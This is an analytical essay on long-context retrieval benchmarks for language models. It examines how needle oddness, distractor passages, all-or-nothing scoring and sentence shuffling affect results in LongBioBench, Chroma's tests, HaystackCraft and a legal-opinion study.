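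It also doesn't specify whether the gaps are percentage points or relative changes, which affects what the largest gap, 88.9%, means. If it is a difference in points, or a share of the score among the essays, then the score among the biographies was at most 11.1%. Such a low score is hard to reconcile with the project's other results. *LongBio Benchmark*, the guide to the project's code, reports an average of 87.1% for the Qwen model on the understanding tasks at 128,000 tokens. There are six of these tasks, counting the questions about two, five and ten people separately. If all six have equal weight, a single score of 11.1% would limit the average to 85.2% even if the other five scores were perfect.

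The 88.9% might instead be a result for InternLM, which averaged 68.6% on the same tasks, or for a reasoning task. It might also be a difference measured relative to the lower score, in which case a model could have scored 50% with the needles among the biographies and about 94% with them among the essays.

### One mark for ten answers

The main evidence that models rely on the shortcut more as tasks get harder is that the gap grows, but the scoring would make it grow even if their reliance stayed the same. When a question asks about several people, LongBioBench gives credit only if every answer is right. A model that finds each fact with probability p, independently of the others, gets all n right with probability pⁿ.

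Suppose a model finds 99% of single facts among the essays and 91% among the biographies, a difference close to the reported 7.9%. The table shows what happens when the question asks for more facts and the chance of finding each stays the same.

| Facts asked for | Score among essays | Score among biographies | Gap in points | Gap as share of essay score | Gap as share of biography score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
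| 1 | 99.0% | 91.0% | 8.0 | 8% | 9% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 82.8% | 15.2 | 16% | 18% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 62.4% | 32.7 | 34% | 52% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 38.9% | 51.5 | 57% | 132% |

With five facts, the arithmetic alone more than accounts for the reported 28.3%. It may also account for the 88.9%, depending on what the percentage means. If the figure is in points or a share of the essay score, ten facts would not be enough to produce it, and something else must make the biographies harder as the number of questions grows. If it is a share of the biography score, the arithmetic would produce an even larger gap with no change in how the model finds each fact.

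Real errors are not independent. A model that misses one fact in a given context may be more likely to miss others there, which would slow the growth of the gap. But asking for ten facts at once may make each one harder to find, which would speed up that growth. Scoring each answer separately would avoid most of the problem, because readers could then see whether the gap per fact had widened.

### What the essays took away

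Scoring cannot explain the 7.9% gap on questions about one person. But the swap changed how well the needle fit the surrounding text and also removed more than a thousand distractors from the longest contexts.

To answer the question about Andrew Xavier Jimenez's hobby in a 128,000-token haystack of biographies, the model has to find the right sentence among about 1,250 that begin with "The hobby of". If the program picks names evenly from its lists, about a dozen other people have the same first name, another dozen the same middle name, and another dozen the same surname, so the model has to combine all three names to find the right person. Among Graham's essays, "Xavier" alone would probably be enough. A model could therefore do better among the essays even if it were indifferent to the needle's oddness.

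A separate experiment by Yang and colleagues provides evidence that such competition matters. They varied the share of other biographies that contained the attribute in question while keeping the task and length fixed. The Qwen model's scores fell as that share rose, even though the needle fitted its surroundings equally well throughout.

The size of the needle may also affect the gap. A biography has six sentences, each with the person's name, so it is a larger target than the single sentence used in most needle tests. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in the Haystack* that models have more difficulty with smaller needles. The swap used the same type of needle in both haystacks, so size does not explain why the essays were easier. However, the gap might be larger or smaller for a one-sentence needle.

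### Separating oddness from competition

A better experiment would vary the needle's fit and the presence of distractors independently. With the materials Yang and colleagues already had, this would take four conditions:

| | No distractors | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| **Needle fits** | Other biographies leave out the attribute in question | Other biographies include it |
| **Needle out of place** | One biography among essays | Several people's biographies scattered among essays |

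The swap compared only the top right and bottom left conditions, which differ in both the needle's oddness and the distractors. If oddness makes needles easier to find, scores should be higher in the bottom row than in the top row of the same column. If distractors explain the gap, scores should differ mainly between the columns.

LongBioBench can already come close to the top left condition, because its program can control how often the other biographies mention the attribute. Those biographies would still contain similar names, so a careful tester would also give the person in the needle a name that shares nothing with the rest. *Long Context Transfer from Language to Vision* (2024) is a precedent for the bottom right condition. It planted a magic number for Singapore in Graham's essays, along with three or five magic numbers for other cities. All the planted sentences were equally odd,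 so a model could at best use oddness to narrow the search to four or six sentences, and it still had to use the city's name to choose among them.

The number of distractors should be the same in both rows. Five rival biographies among essays provide much less competition than 1,250, so comparing the two would bring back the original problem. This limits how many distractors the experiment can use, because an essay haystack with a thousand biographies added would no longer be mainly essays.

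A tester could also keep the haystack unchanged and rewrite the needle. Graham could plausibly have mentioned a founder who spent weekends collecting radio-controlled models. One version of the needle could state this fact as a remark in his style and the other as a line from a database, with the same name, the same question and no distractors in either case. The two versions would also need similar lengths and the same words in common with the question, since both affect how easily a model finds a needle. Any difference in scores would then come from how the needle was written.

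### Are numbers easier than words?

A number can make a needle stand out even when its topic fits the surrounding text. Yang and colleagues noticed a possible effect of numbers when some models, including InternLM and Qwen2.5 7B, did better at calculating the difference between two people's ages than at reporting two attributes. This is surprising because a model must find both ages before it can subtract them.

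Their explanation is that these models retrieve numbers more easily than text. When they broke down the retrieval scores by attribute, InternLM, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of Llama 3 adapted to long contexts did best on dates of birth. The version of Qwen2.5 7B with the 1-million-token window scored more evenly across attributes, so not all the models share this advantage.

The comparison between calculation and retrieval is flawed because the calculation prompts included two worked examples and the retrieval prompts had none. The examples may have helped some models more than the subtraction hurt them. The breakdown by attribute avoids this problem, but exact matching may still favour dates because they have one fixed format. A model can give the right hobby or university in slightly different words and get no credit.

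Whatever its cause, this advantage is separate from being out of place, since every standard biography contains a date of birth and the date stands out no more than a hobby does. A magic number in an essay may benefit from both, because it is a number and the essay has few others. Numbers are not always easy to retrieve, though, as Yi 34B's trouble with RULER's 32-digit codes showed.

### Writing advice among research papers

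Chroma tested the effect of fit with two sets of needles, one on writing advice and one on rerankers (programs that reorder search results). It put both sets into each of its two haystacks, and each set fit only one of them.

Chroma checked the fit by averaging each needle's cosine similarity to the five closest passages in the haystack. Among the essays, the writing needles averaged 0.529 and the reranker needles 0.368. Among the papers, the reranker needles averaged 0.654 and the writing needles 0.394.

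Models did significantly better with the out-of-place reranker needles than with the writing needles when the surrounding text was essays, but about equally well with both when it was papers. Chroma concluded that a needle's fit with the surrounding text does not have a uniform effect, and cautioned that two topics are too few to generalise from.

The results are puzzling if being out of place makes a needle easier to find. The difference in similarity between the two sets was larger among the papers (0.260) than among the essays (0.161), so the out-of-place needles should have had a greater advantage in the papers.

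But the question changed along with the needle. The reranker question asked which low-latency reranker is preferred for scientific domains, which may be easier than the question about a classmate's writing advice. The reranker needles were also somewhat closer to their question in meaning and wording.

A simple model shows how this could hide an effect of fit. Suppose the reranker question is easier by *a* points in any haystack, and being out of place adds *f* points to any needle's score. Among the essays, the reranker needles have both advantages and lead by *a* + *f*. Among the papers, the writing needles are out of place, so the reranker needles lead by only *a* − *f*. A lead of about zero among the papers means that *a* and *f* are about equal, so each accounts for about half of the lead among the essays. On these assumptions, being out of place helps just as much among the papers,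 but the easier reranker question cancels the effect there.

This makes Chroma's results better evidence that fit has some effect than they first appear. But the two advantages may not add up as assumed, especially if some scores were too close to 100% to rise further. And *f* still combines the effect of oddness with the effect of a lack of distractors. Neither haystack already answered the questions, but Graham often writes about writing, and the papers often discuss search. The model therefore had to distinguish a needle from passages on the same subject only when the needle matched its haystack. For example, Graham's essays contain plenty of advice that a model might confuse with a classmate's tip, but probably nothing about rerankers.

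### Odd needles that models still miss

Models can miss a needle even when it doesn't fit the surrounding text. In NoLiMa, the sentence about Yuki and the Semper Opera House has nothing to do with the book passages around it, yet models often missed it in long texts. Llama 3.3 70B found it reliably when the question repeated the sentence's words, so the sentence's oddness helped the model little without that shared wording.

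The needle may not have been very odd, though. NoLiMa's haystacks switch between book passages every few lines, and novels often mention where characters live. A sentence that introduces a new character stands out much less there than a magic number does in an essay. A model could also notice the sentence and still fail to connect the opera house with Dresden. NoLiMa therefore shows that models can fail even when the needle is unrelated to the surrounding text. It leaves open how much a more obvious oddity would help, or how much oddness helps when the question and the needle already share words.

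In LongBioBench, by contrast, the needles fit their surroundings and the questions repeat the person's name. *LongBio Benchmark* reports that GPT-4o averaged 98.0% on the six understanding tasks at 128,000 tokens. Those tasks include finding facts about ten people, with credit only if all ten are right. So GPT-4o did not need an out-of-place needle, even in a context four times as long as the 32,000 tokens at which it struggled with NoLiMa. The two tests differ in many ways, but for this model the matching name seems to have mattered much more than the needle's fit.

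Other models depended more on easy conditions. Llama 3.1 70B found 99.6% of single needles among essays at 128,000 tokens in RULER, but averaged 32.2% on LongBioBench's understanding tasks at the same length. It could handle the biographies in shorter contexts, averaging 90.9% at 64,000 tokens. A near-perfect score with an out-of-place needle can therefore hide a serious weakness, though extra distractors and stricter scoring on several tasks may explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks.

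### Asking for the planted sentence without the question

A more direct test would leave out the question. The tester would plant the needle as usual, tell the model that one sentence in the text comes from somewhere else, and ask the model to quote it. The model would have no words to match and no topic to look for, so it would have to rely on the needle's poor fit with the surrounding text. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Chroma ran this test.

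The results would be most useful alongside ordinary scores for the same needles, lengths and depths. If a model answered the question correctly at 100,000 tokens but could not pick out the planted sentence, the sentence's oddness alone would probably not explain how the model found the answer. If the model could do both, and also gave more wrong answers when the needle was harder to pick out, the evidence that it relied on oddness would be much stronger.

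A model that finds the needle when asked for an odd sentence may not look for odd sentences when it answers a question. A tester with access to the model's attention weights could check this by planting the same needle and asking about something else in the text. If the needle still received much more attention than an ordinary sentence in the same place, that would show it stands out even when the question isn't about it.

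## Filler text that contains no competing answers

A needle is also easier to find when nothing else in the haystack looks like an answer. In a haystack of research papers, a model can answer Chroma's question about a college classmate's best writing advice by finding any writing advice. If the haystack also contains a professor's advice and a school friend's, the model has to use the whole question.

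### How distractors take attention from the needle

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) expresses this competition as a formula using logits, the attention scores that a model computes before turning them into weights. The logit margin of a passage is the average logit of the needle's tokens minus the average logit of that passage's tokens.

Suppose the needle's tokens have an average logit of 5. If the filler averages 1, the needle leads by 4. A hard distractor, which closely resembles an answer, might average 4 and cut that lead to 1, even though the needle matches the question equally well in both cases. In unrelated filler, even a weak match can give the needle a comfortable lead.

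Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the logits. If the needle counts as 1, another passage of the same length with margin m therefore counts as e⁻ᵐ. Now suppose N other passages surround the needle. A share p of them are hard distractors and the rest are filler. The needle's share of the attention is

1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb)

Here a is the combined pull of the N passages if all of them were filler, which is N times e⁻ᵐ, where m is the filler's margin, and b is the same quantity if all of them were hard distractors. Gao and colleagues count the other passages in tokens but leave out the length of the needle, which makes a and b too large by a factor of 100 or more. The formula here corrects this by counting in units of the needle's length. Their full formula also has a small term for the question and the instructions.

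With 100 other passages and margins of 4 and 1, a is 1.83 and b is 36.8. The needle's share of the attention then falls as follows:

| Hard distractors among the 100 passages | Needle's share of attention |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

The first ten hard distractors cause about 60% of the total drop in the needle's share of attention. Each one takes as much attention as 20 passages of filler, so the first few outweigh all the filler combined. Later distractors add just as much to the denominator of the needle's share, but the denominator is already large, so going from 90 to 100 lowers the share by only 0.003.

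### Measuring the first tenth

To see whether accuracy falls in the same way, Gao and colleagues took questions from four public sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. Each question came with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, which served as the needle. They surrounded it with three kinds of passage, each about 100 to 150 tokens long:

- repetitions of the passkey filler about green grass and blue sky
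- random passages from Wikipedia
- hard distractors, which are Wikipedia passages that the search formula BM25 ranked highly for the question

Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to remove any hard distractors that contained the answer. They then mixed hard distractors with one of the other two kinds in 12 proportions from 0% to 100%, shuffled the passages, and tested four models at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They used 200 examples per setting and graded the models' answers with GPT-4o mini.

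Their drop ratio is the accuracy lost between 0% and 10% hard distractors, divided by the accuracy lost between 0% and 100%. If every distractor lowered accuracy equally, the ratio would be 0.1. The table shows results on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with repeated filler making up the rest of the text.

| Model | No hard distractors | 1% | 10% | 100% | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
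| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 0.50 |

The paper's text assigns the ratio of 0.58 to Qwen2.5 7B, but its accuracy figures show that this ratio belongs to Llama 3.1 8B. The ratios are rough, since a score of 80% on 200 examples has a standard error of nearly 3 points, but all four are far above 0.1.

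A tenth of a 128,000-token context, though, is about 100 passages of near-answers. At 1%, or about ten passages, only the smallest model lost more than 4 points. In a 4,000-token context, where a tenth is about three passages, Llama 3.1 8B lost no points.

A test with repeated filler reveals little about the effect of length. In the same data, Llama 3.1 8B's score in repeated filler fell only from 89.0% to 87.0% as the text grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, a change within sampling error. Among hard distractors, its score fell from 82.5% to 62.0% over the same range.

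### Random passages against hard ones

Unlike hard distractors, repeated filler contains no competing answers, but it also makes the needle stand out, since the needle is a Wikipedia passage among sentences about grass and sky. Part of the performance gap between the two could come from this second difference. The random Wikipedia passages help to separate the two effects because they have the same form as the needle but almost never look like an answer to the question.

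| Question set | Model | Repeated filler | Random passages | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 82.5% | 62.0% |
| | Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 93.5% | 77.5% |
| | Qwen3-Next 80B | 99.5% | 98.0% | 87.0% |
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| | Qwen3-Next 80B | 98.0% | 97.5% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 49.0% | 48.0% |
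| | Qwen3-Next 80B | 90.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

On the first three sets, these two models did almost as well among random passages as in repeated filler, but lost 11 to 20.5 points when hard distractors replaced the random passages. This is good evidence that competing answers themselves make the task harder. It is not conclusive, because hard distractors also share the needle's topic, which makes the needle fit its surroundings better. The two effects are hard to separate, since text that resembles an answer is usually about the same topic.

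HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, shows the opposite pattern. Both models lost 21 points when random passages replaced the repeated filler, and hard distractors made almost no further difference. Gao and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps the hard distractors sometimes supply useful background for multi-step questions, which would offset the harm they do.

Weaker models can also struggle on simpler questions when the filler is varied, unrelated text with no competing answers. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 68.0% in repeated filler and 44.5% among random passages, a drop of 23.5 points. It lost a further 12 points with hard distractors.

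### Where the formula simplifies

Gao and colleagues measured the margins in Llama 3.1 8B, using the attention heads that gave the right passage the highest logits. They chose the heads on 50 examples and measured the margins on the other 150. The margins were about 7 to 10 for repeated filler and about 2 to 3 for hard distractors. The average gap of 5.83 means that one token of a hard distractor receives as much attention as about 340 tokens of filler.

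These measurements support the main assumption, but the formula treats the margins as fixed, while the measured gap shrank from 8.0 with 1% hard distractors to 4.1 with 90%. The formula also gives every token in a passage the same logit. In a real passage, a few high-scoring tokens can receive most of the attention, which an average logit would not reveal.

Accuracy also does not fall in proportion to attention. With 1,000 other passages and margins of 8.5 and 2.5, near the middle of the measured ranges, the needle's share of the attention would fall from 0.83 to 0.11 when hard distractors replace the first tenth of those passages, and to 0.01 when they replace all of them. The first tenth would therefore account for 88% of the loss in attention, compared with the 58% that Gao and colleagues found for accuracy. Llama still answered 62% of the questions correctly when every other passage was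 a hard distractor, so a small share of attention is often enough.

Gao and colleagues tried to restore the needle's share of attention by dividing all the logits by 0.9, which widens the gaps between them, but accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They suggest that the change disrupted a model trained without it. They may be right, but the experiment still gives no direct evidence that more attention on the needle would have corrected the answers.

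Their filtering experiments are harder to reconcile with the formula. One started with 80% hard distractors and removed only those, while the other did the same with random passages. Both shortened the text from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens. If random passages draw as little attention as the repeated filler did, removing them should barely have helped. Yet the two methods brought nearly equal gains until the text was down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard distractors helped more only below that length, as their share approached zero. Gao and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to the shorter text. If so, length does some harm that the competition for attention doesn't account for.

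Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026), in *UNREAL*, found a much larger benefit from removing text. They split NoLiMa's haystacks into chunks of about 140 tokens, used a model's own internal representations to pick the most relevant ones, and gave the same model only those. Accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 1.0% to 24.83%. Keeping more chunks improved accuracy at first, because the selection was more likely to include the needle, but keeping too many reduced it. Kinderman and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra distractors.

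### Four pieces of bad advice

Search results are a blunt tool for making distractors, since a passage can be about the right subject without looking much like an answer. Chroma wrote its distractors by hand. The needle for the question about writing advice recommends writing every week. Each of the four distractors gives different advice and fails the question in one respect:

- The advice came from a college professor.
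- It was the worst advice from the classmate, not the best.
- The classmate was from high school.
- The writer once thought it the best advice but has since changed their mind.

A model has to determine who gave the advice, when, and what the writer thinks of it now, because it can't reject all four by checking a single word.

Chroma chose a needle that was worded much like the question and that models usually found when there were no distractors. It tested the needle alone, with one distractor, and with all four, placing the distractors at random positions. Even one distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. The needle and four distractors add only five sentences to a long text, so comparing the conditions at any given length isolates the effect of the distractors well.

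Adding distractors also prevents a model from identifying the needle just because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. In the results that Chroma describes in most detail, the haystack consisted of research papers, so the needle and the four distractors were equally out of place. A model that looked for odd sentences would have found all five and still had to choose between them.

Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others. When all four were present, models most often gave the answers from the second and third. If Chroma numbered the distractors in the order it lists them, those two are the worst advice from the right classmate and the best advice from a high-school classmate. But Chroma used only one needle and one set of distractors per haystack, and it shows the sizes of the effects only in graphs, so the results provide little evidence of how much a typical distractor would lower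 accuracy.

Models also failed in different ways. When unsure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer. GPT models gave wrong answers most often, and stated them confidently. A needle score counts both as failures, although a user asking about a contract would much rather hear that the model can't find the clause than get the terms of a different one. This difference between models would be much harder to see in a haystack with no distractors, because the filler contains no plausible wrong answer.

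### More rivals among the biographies

Yang and colleagues varied how many of LongBioBench's other biographies mentioned the attribute being asked about. They tested the effect on two tasks, calculating the difference between two people's ages and finding a fact in biographies written in the first person. They chose tasks on which the Qwen model had moderate scores, so the scores could rise or fall.

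Adding distractors lowered scores more on the calculation than on the retrieval. The needle's depth also mattered more in the calculation, where the model did worst with needles in the middle. This fits a general pattern in which some difficulties appear only when a task is hard enough, which is another reason an easy needle test can miss them.

Yang and colleagues tested only one small model, and the strong negative correlation they report doesn't show whether most of the loss came early, as it did for Gao and colleagues. LongBioBench's distractors are also easier to reject than Chroma's. Each one states a fact about another person, so a model can rule them all out by matching the full name.

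### Haystacks made of search results

Many applications search a collection of documents and give a model the top results, so the haystack consists of the documents that the search program ranked highest. *Haystack Engineering* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HaystackCraft, a benchmark that imitates this. It has 500 questions, and 80% of them require facts from two to four Wikipedia articles. Those articles are the needles, and the haystack is filled with the other articles that a search program ranks highest for the question, out of nearly 7 million in the English Wikipedia.

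Li and colleagues compared several search methods. BM25 ranks articles by the words they share with the question, while a dense retriever compares embeddings to find articles with a similar meaning. A third method starts with either ranking and moves up articles that other highly ranked articles link to. The scores are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match.

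| Model | Needles only | 128K, BM25 | 128K, dense retriever | 128K, BM25 and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7 | 30.7 | 25.9 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.7 | 51.7 | 49.0 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70.2 | 60.6 | 60.1 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.3 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 65.7 |
| o4-mini | 76.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 69.9 |

Llama 3.1 70B lost more than half its score, although it found 99.6% of single needles among essays at this length in RULER. The other models in the table lost much less. In a separate run on 100 of the questions, with BM25 and links, two models from 2025 also had smaller drops: GPT-5 fell from 78.3 to 75.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 75.9 to 69.7. Realistic distractors evidently don't sharply lower every model's score.

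The drop from the first column to the others reflects both length and distractors, which increase together in these haystacks. HaystackCraft has no version padded with unrelated articles to show the effect of length alone. Comparing search methods at 128,000 tokens holds length fixed, and all 12 models in the main test scored 0.5 to 5.7 points lower with the dense retriever than with BM25. Articles with a similar meaning therefore seem to be slightly stronger distractors than articles with the same words, and Gao and colleagues, who used BM25, may have understated the harm distractors can do.

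Part of the difference between search methods comes from the order of the articles, since each method's ranking also determines where the needles end up. Li and colleagues reran the test with the articles in random order. Llama 3.1 70B's scores then ranged from 26.5 to 33.5 across methods, compared with 25.1 to 37.1 in ranked order, so the choice of distractors still mattered, but less than the ranked results suggest. For Gemma 3 27B, the order mattered more than the search method. Shuffling the articles lowered its score with BM25 from 51.7 to 38.9.

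Models can also create their own distractors. In another test, Li and colleagues made models summarise what they had read and rewrite the question before searching again. When asked which body of water is near where John Dury died, Gemma 3 12B mistook his birthplace, Edinburgh, for his place of death. It added Edinburgh to the new question, so the search returned more articles about the city, and the model never recovered from the mistake.

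Scores usually fell as the number of rounds increased, but the haystack wasn't always the cause. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 72.5 after one round to 40.7 after three. With no distractor articles, the drop was larger, from 79.9 to 40.8. In some cases the model had turned an open question into a multiple-choice one and answered "A".

### Is it just a harder task?

A defender of the plain needle test could reply that distractors change the task by requiring a different ability. A model may find the only piece of writing advice in a text but fail to tell a classmate's advice from a professor's, and its high score on the plain test would still be correct. Another reason to leave distractors out is that a test of length should, as Chroma argues, keep the difficulty of the task constant, and adding distractors as the haystack grows makes the task harder.

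The results of Gao and colleagues offer some support for this reply. A 4,000-token context made up entirely of hard distractors contains about 30 of them, as does a 128,000-token context with 3% hard distractors and 97% repeated filler. Comparing each with a context of the same length that has only repeated filler shows how much 30 distractors lower performance in a short text and in a long one. The table averages this drop over the four question sets.

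| Model | Points lost to about 30 hard distractors at 4K | Points lost to about 30 hard distractors at 128K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.9 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 4.9 | 7.0 |

For three of the four models, the distractors did about as much harm in the short text as in the long one, allowing for sampling error. Those models had trouble telling passages apart even in the short text. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same number of distractors did much more harm in the long text, which agrees with what Chroma found when it kept the number at one or four.

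The reply is therefore a good defence of the test, but not of the claim that the model can use its whole window. A model that finds a lone needle at 128,000 tokens can retrieve information over that distance, and a tester who wants to know only that should keep the haystack free of competing answers. In a plain needle test, the haystack can grow from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens while the number of plausible answers stays at one. A longer contract or case file usually contains more clauses, dates and names that resemble the one a reader wants, so telling them apart becomes harder as the text grows.

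## Haystacks whose sentences have been shuffled

In 2025, two research groups compared ordinary text with text whose sentences had been shuffled, and in both comparisons the models did better on the shuffled text. If models found needles because an out-of-place sentence breaks the flow of the text, they should do better on the ordinary text, since in shuffled text every sentence interrupts the one before it and the needle no longer stands out in this way.

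### Graham's essays in random order

Chroma made two versions each of its essay and research-paper haystacks. The original version kept the sentences within each excerpt in order. The shuffled version put sentences from the whole haystack in random order, which kept the subject and vocabulary but destroyed the argument. The rest of the set-up was the same as in Chroma's other needle tests.

Models did better on the shuffled version than on the original, the opposite of what Chroma expected. Chroma describes the pattern as consistent across all 18 models and the different pairings of needles and haystacks. However, its graph shows the average over the models, and Chroma didn't run every model in every experiment, so the claim about the average is better supported than any claim about a particular model.

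Chroma's report doesn't quantify the effect, but in a later account of the project, Chroma wrote that shuffling "slightly improves" performance. hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), an annotated version of a talk by the Chroma researcher Kelly Hong, also describes the models as doing slightly better. An effect that small would hardly matter to someone choosing a model, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if a break in the flow gave the needle away.

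Chroma tested many models but used only two haystacks, so a quirk of those texts could skew every model's results in the same direction. Chroma also doesn't specify whether it cut the haystacks to length before or after shuffling. If it shuffled first, a short shuffled haystack would contain sentences from dozens of essays, while a short original might contain only one or two essays. The two versions would then differ in content as well as order.

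The result is also consistent with part of the out-of-place hypothesis. After shuffling, a sentence about rerankers still differs in topic and style from Graham's sentences, so a model could still notice it. Shuffling removes only the break in the argument, and even that break may help a little if some other property of coherent text hurts performance slightly more.

### Court opinions in and out of order

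Srikumar, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Haystack*, ran a similar comparison on US court opinions. They took the opinions from CourtListener, an online database of case law, and used only those that became public after 1 July 2024, so that the models would not have seen them in training. The needle was a detail that occurred once in the opinion. There were three tasks:

- **Decision (62 cases).** The model says in one word whether the court affirmed or reversed.
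- **Author (62 cases).** The model answers yes or no to whether a named person, such as Karen Moore, is "mentioned or identifiable" in the case.
- **Citation (100 cases).** The model answers yes or no to whether the text cites a particular source, such as "2015 UT 45". Half the citations are real, and half are fakes made by swapping digits in real ones.

Each model answered from the intact opinion, from a locally shuffled version in which text moved only short distances, and from a globally shuffled version in which text could move anywhere. The models also answered without the opinion, to check whether they were relying on memory.

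| Model | No text | Intact | Locally shuffled | Globally shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 72.3% | 60.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 75.5% | 65.2% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 65.8% | 55.9% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | 86.8% | 73.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.4% | 81.0% | 69.7% | 90.3% |

Without the text, the models did no better than a coin toss, so their answers did not come from memorized cases. Compared with the intact text, local shuffling lowered their accuracy by about 10 to 13 points, and global shuffling raised it by 9 to 15. Srikumar and colleagues call this a J-shaped curve. Their plot, which covers only Gemini 1.5 Pro, shows accuracy dipping when the text moves short distances and peaking when it can move anywhere.

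These gaps are much larger than the slight improvement Chroma describes, and correcting for guessing widens them. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest with even odds, it scores k + (1 − k)/2. By that formula, GPT-4o got 45% right without guessing when the text was intact, 21% when it was shuffled locally and 74% when it was shuffled globally.

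Srikumar and colleagues also checked whether the needle's position could explain the gap. In the local shuffles, they found little correlation between position and accuracy. Position is therefore an unlikely cause, though moving the needle through an otherwise intact opinion would test this more directly.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rate rose 3.1 times as fast with document length on intact opinions as on globally shuffled ones (p = 0.0009). The exact ratio deserves little weight, because the error rate on shuffled text barely changed with length, and a small difference in that near-zero slope would change the ratio a lot. Longer opinions may also contain more complex arguments, so length alone may not explain the rise on intact text.

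### Where the legal scores are weak

The author task may have had no negative cases, since Srikumar and colleagues describe fakes for the citation task but mention none for the author task. If every name did appear in its case, a model could score 100% by always answering yes. A model that answered yes to 72% of the questions on intact text and 87% on shuffled text would gain 15 points, and the gain might reflect a greater tendency to answer yes instead of better retrieval. The citation task doesn't have this problem, because a model that always answers yes gets only half the answers right.

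The no-text scores probably come from only one task, so they may not rule this out, even though a task with only one right answer need not produce scores near 50%. Four of the five scores equal 30, 31 or 32 right answers out of 62, and the caption refers to a single "legal classification task". That sounds like the decision task, where guessing would score about 50% if the court affirmed in roughly half the cases.

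The table gives one score per model and condition, so it is also unclear which tasks the main scores cover. Srikumar and colleagues apparently ran each test five times, and five runs of 62 cases make 310 answers. Nine of the ten scores for intact and globally shuffled text match a whole number of correct answers out of 310, while only about three in ten scores with that many digits would match by chance. The main scores may therefore come from just one of the 62-case tasks.

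Another figure in the paper also shows higher error rates on intact text than on shuffled text. Its caption says they are 1.2 to 2 times as high, but the scores in the table give ratios from 1.8 for Llama to 3.4 for Claude. The caption may cover all three tasks while the table does not, in which case the overall effect is smaller than the table suggests.

A score of 75% has a standard error of about 5.5 points on 62 cases and 2.9 points on all 224. Repeating each case five times reduces the noise in the models' answers but adds no new opinions. But each model answered questions about the same opinions in every condition, which makes the comparison more precise than these errors imply, and all five models' scores moved in the same direction. The gap between intact and shuffled text is probably real for these cases, though it may reflect how the models answer more than what they find.

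### "Reading" against "recall"

Srikumar and colleagues suggest that the curve reflects two ways of processing text. In an intact opinion, a model "reads", using cues that link one sentence to the next. Local shuffling disrupts these cues but leaves enough of them for the model to keep reading. Global shuffling removes them all, so the model switches to blind "recall" of individual details, which is more accurate.

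They express the loss of cues as pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word w and a context c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))]

They assign this quantity a baseline value n for intact text and zero for globally shuffled text, reasoning that global shuffling makes any word equally likely to appear in any context. They did not measure it in either case.

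Shuffling a text's sentences while keeping each one whole preserves some of the text's information. A shuffled tax opinion still consists of sentences about tax, so its words make a citation to a tax case more likely than a citation to a murder trial. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, measured how much information survives several kinds of shuffling. They trained small models on Wikipedia text to predict words with and without 512 extra tokens of earlier context, then trained others with a scrambled version of those tokens. The share of information lost is how much scrambling worsened the predictions, divided by how much the unscrambled extra context improved them.

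| Change to the earlier context | Loss for the next 256 tokens | Loss for the 256 tokens after that |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in random order | 17% | 14% |
| All words in random order | 41% | 84% |

Sentence shuffling thus left more than four fifths of the usable information in place. Word shuffling removed more, but what remained was still far from the assumed zero. These were small models that had trained on scrambled text, and O'Connor and Andreas warn that question answering might give different results. A model trained only on ordinary prose may make less use of the information that remains. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models rely less on overall word frequency as they read further into an ordinary passage. When the passage's tokens were in random order, the models relied heavily on word frequency throughout.

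Srikumar and colleagues don't specify which units of text their global shuffle moved. Their formula and their phrase "needle word" suggest single words, but shuffling single words would break up "2015 UT 45" and separate "Karen" from "Moore", while leaving the word "affirmed" intact. If the local shuffle broke up phrases and the global one moved whole sentences, that difference alone could produce the J shape, because only the local shuffle would damage the needle.

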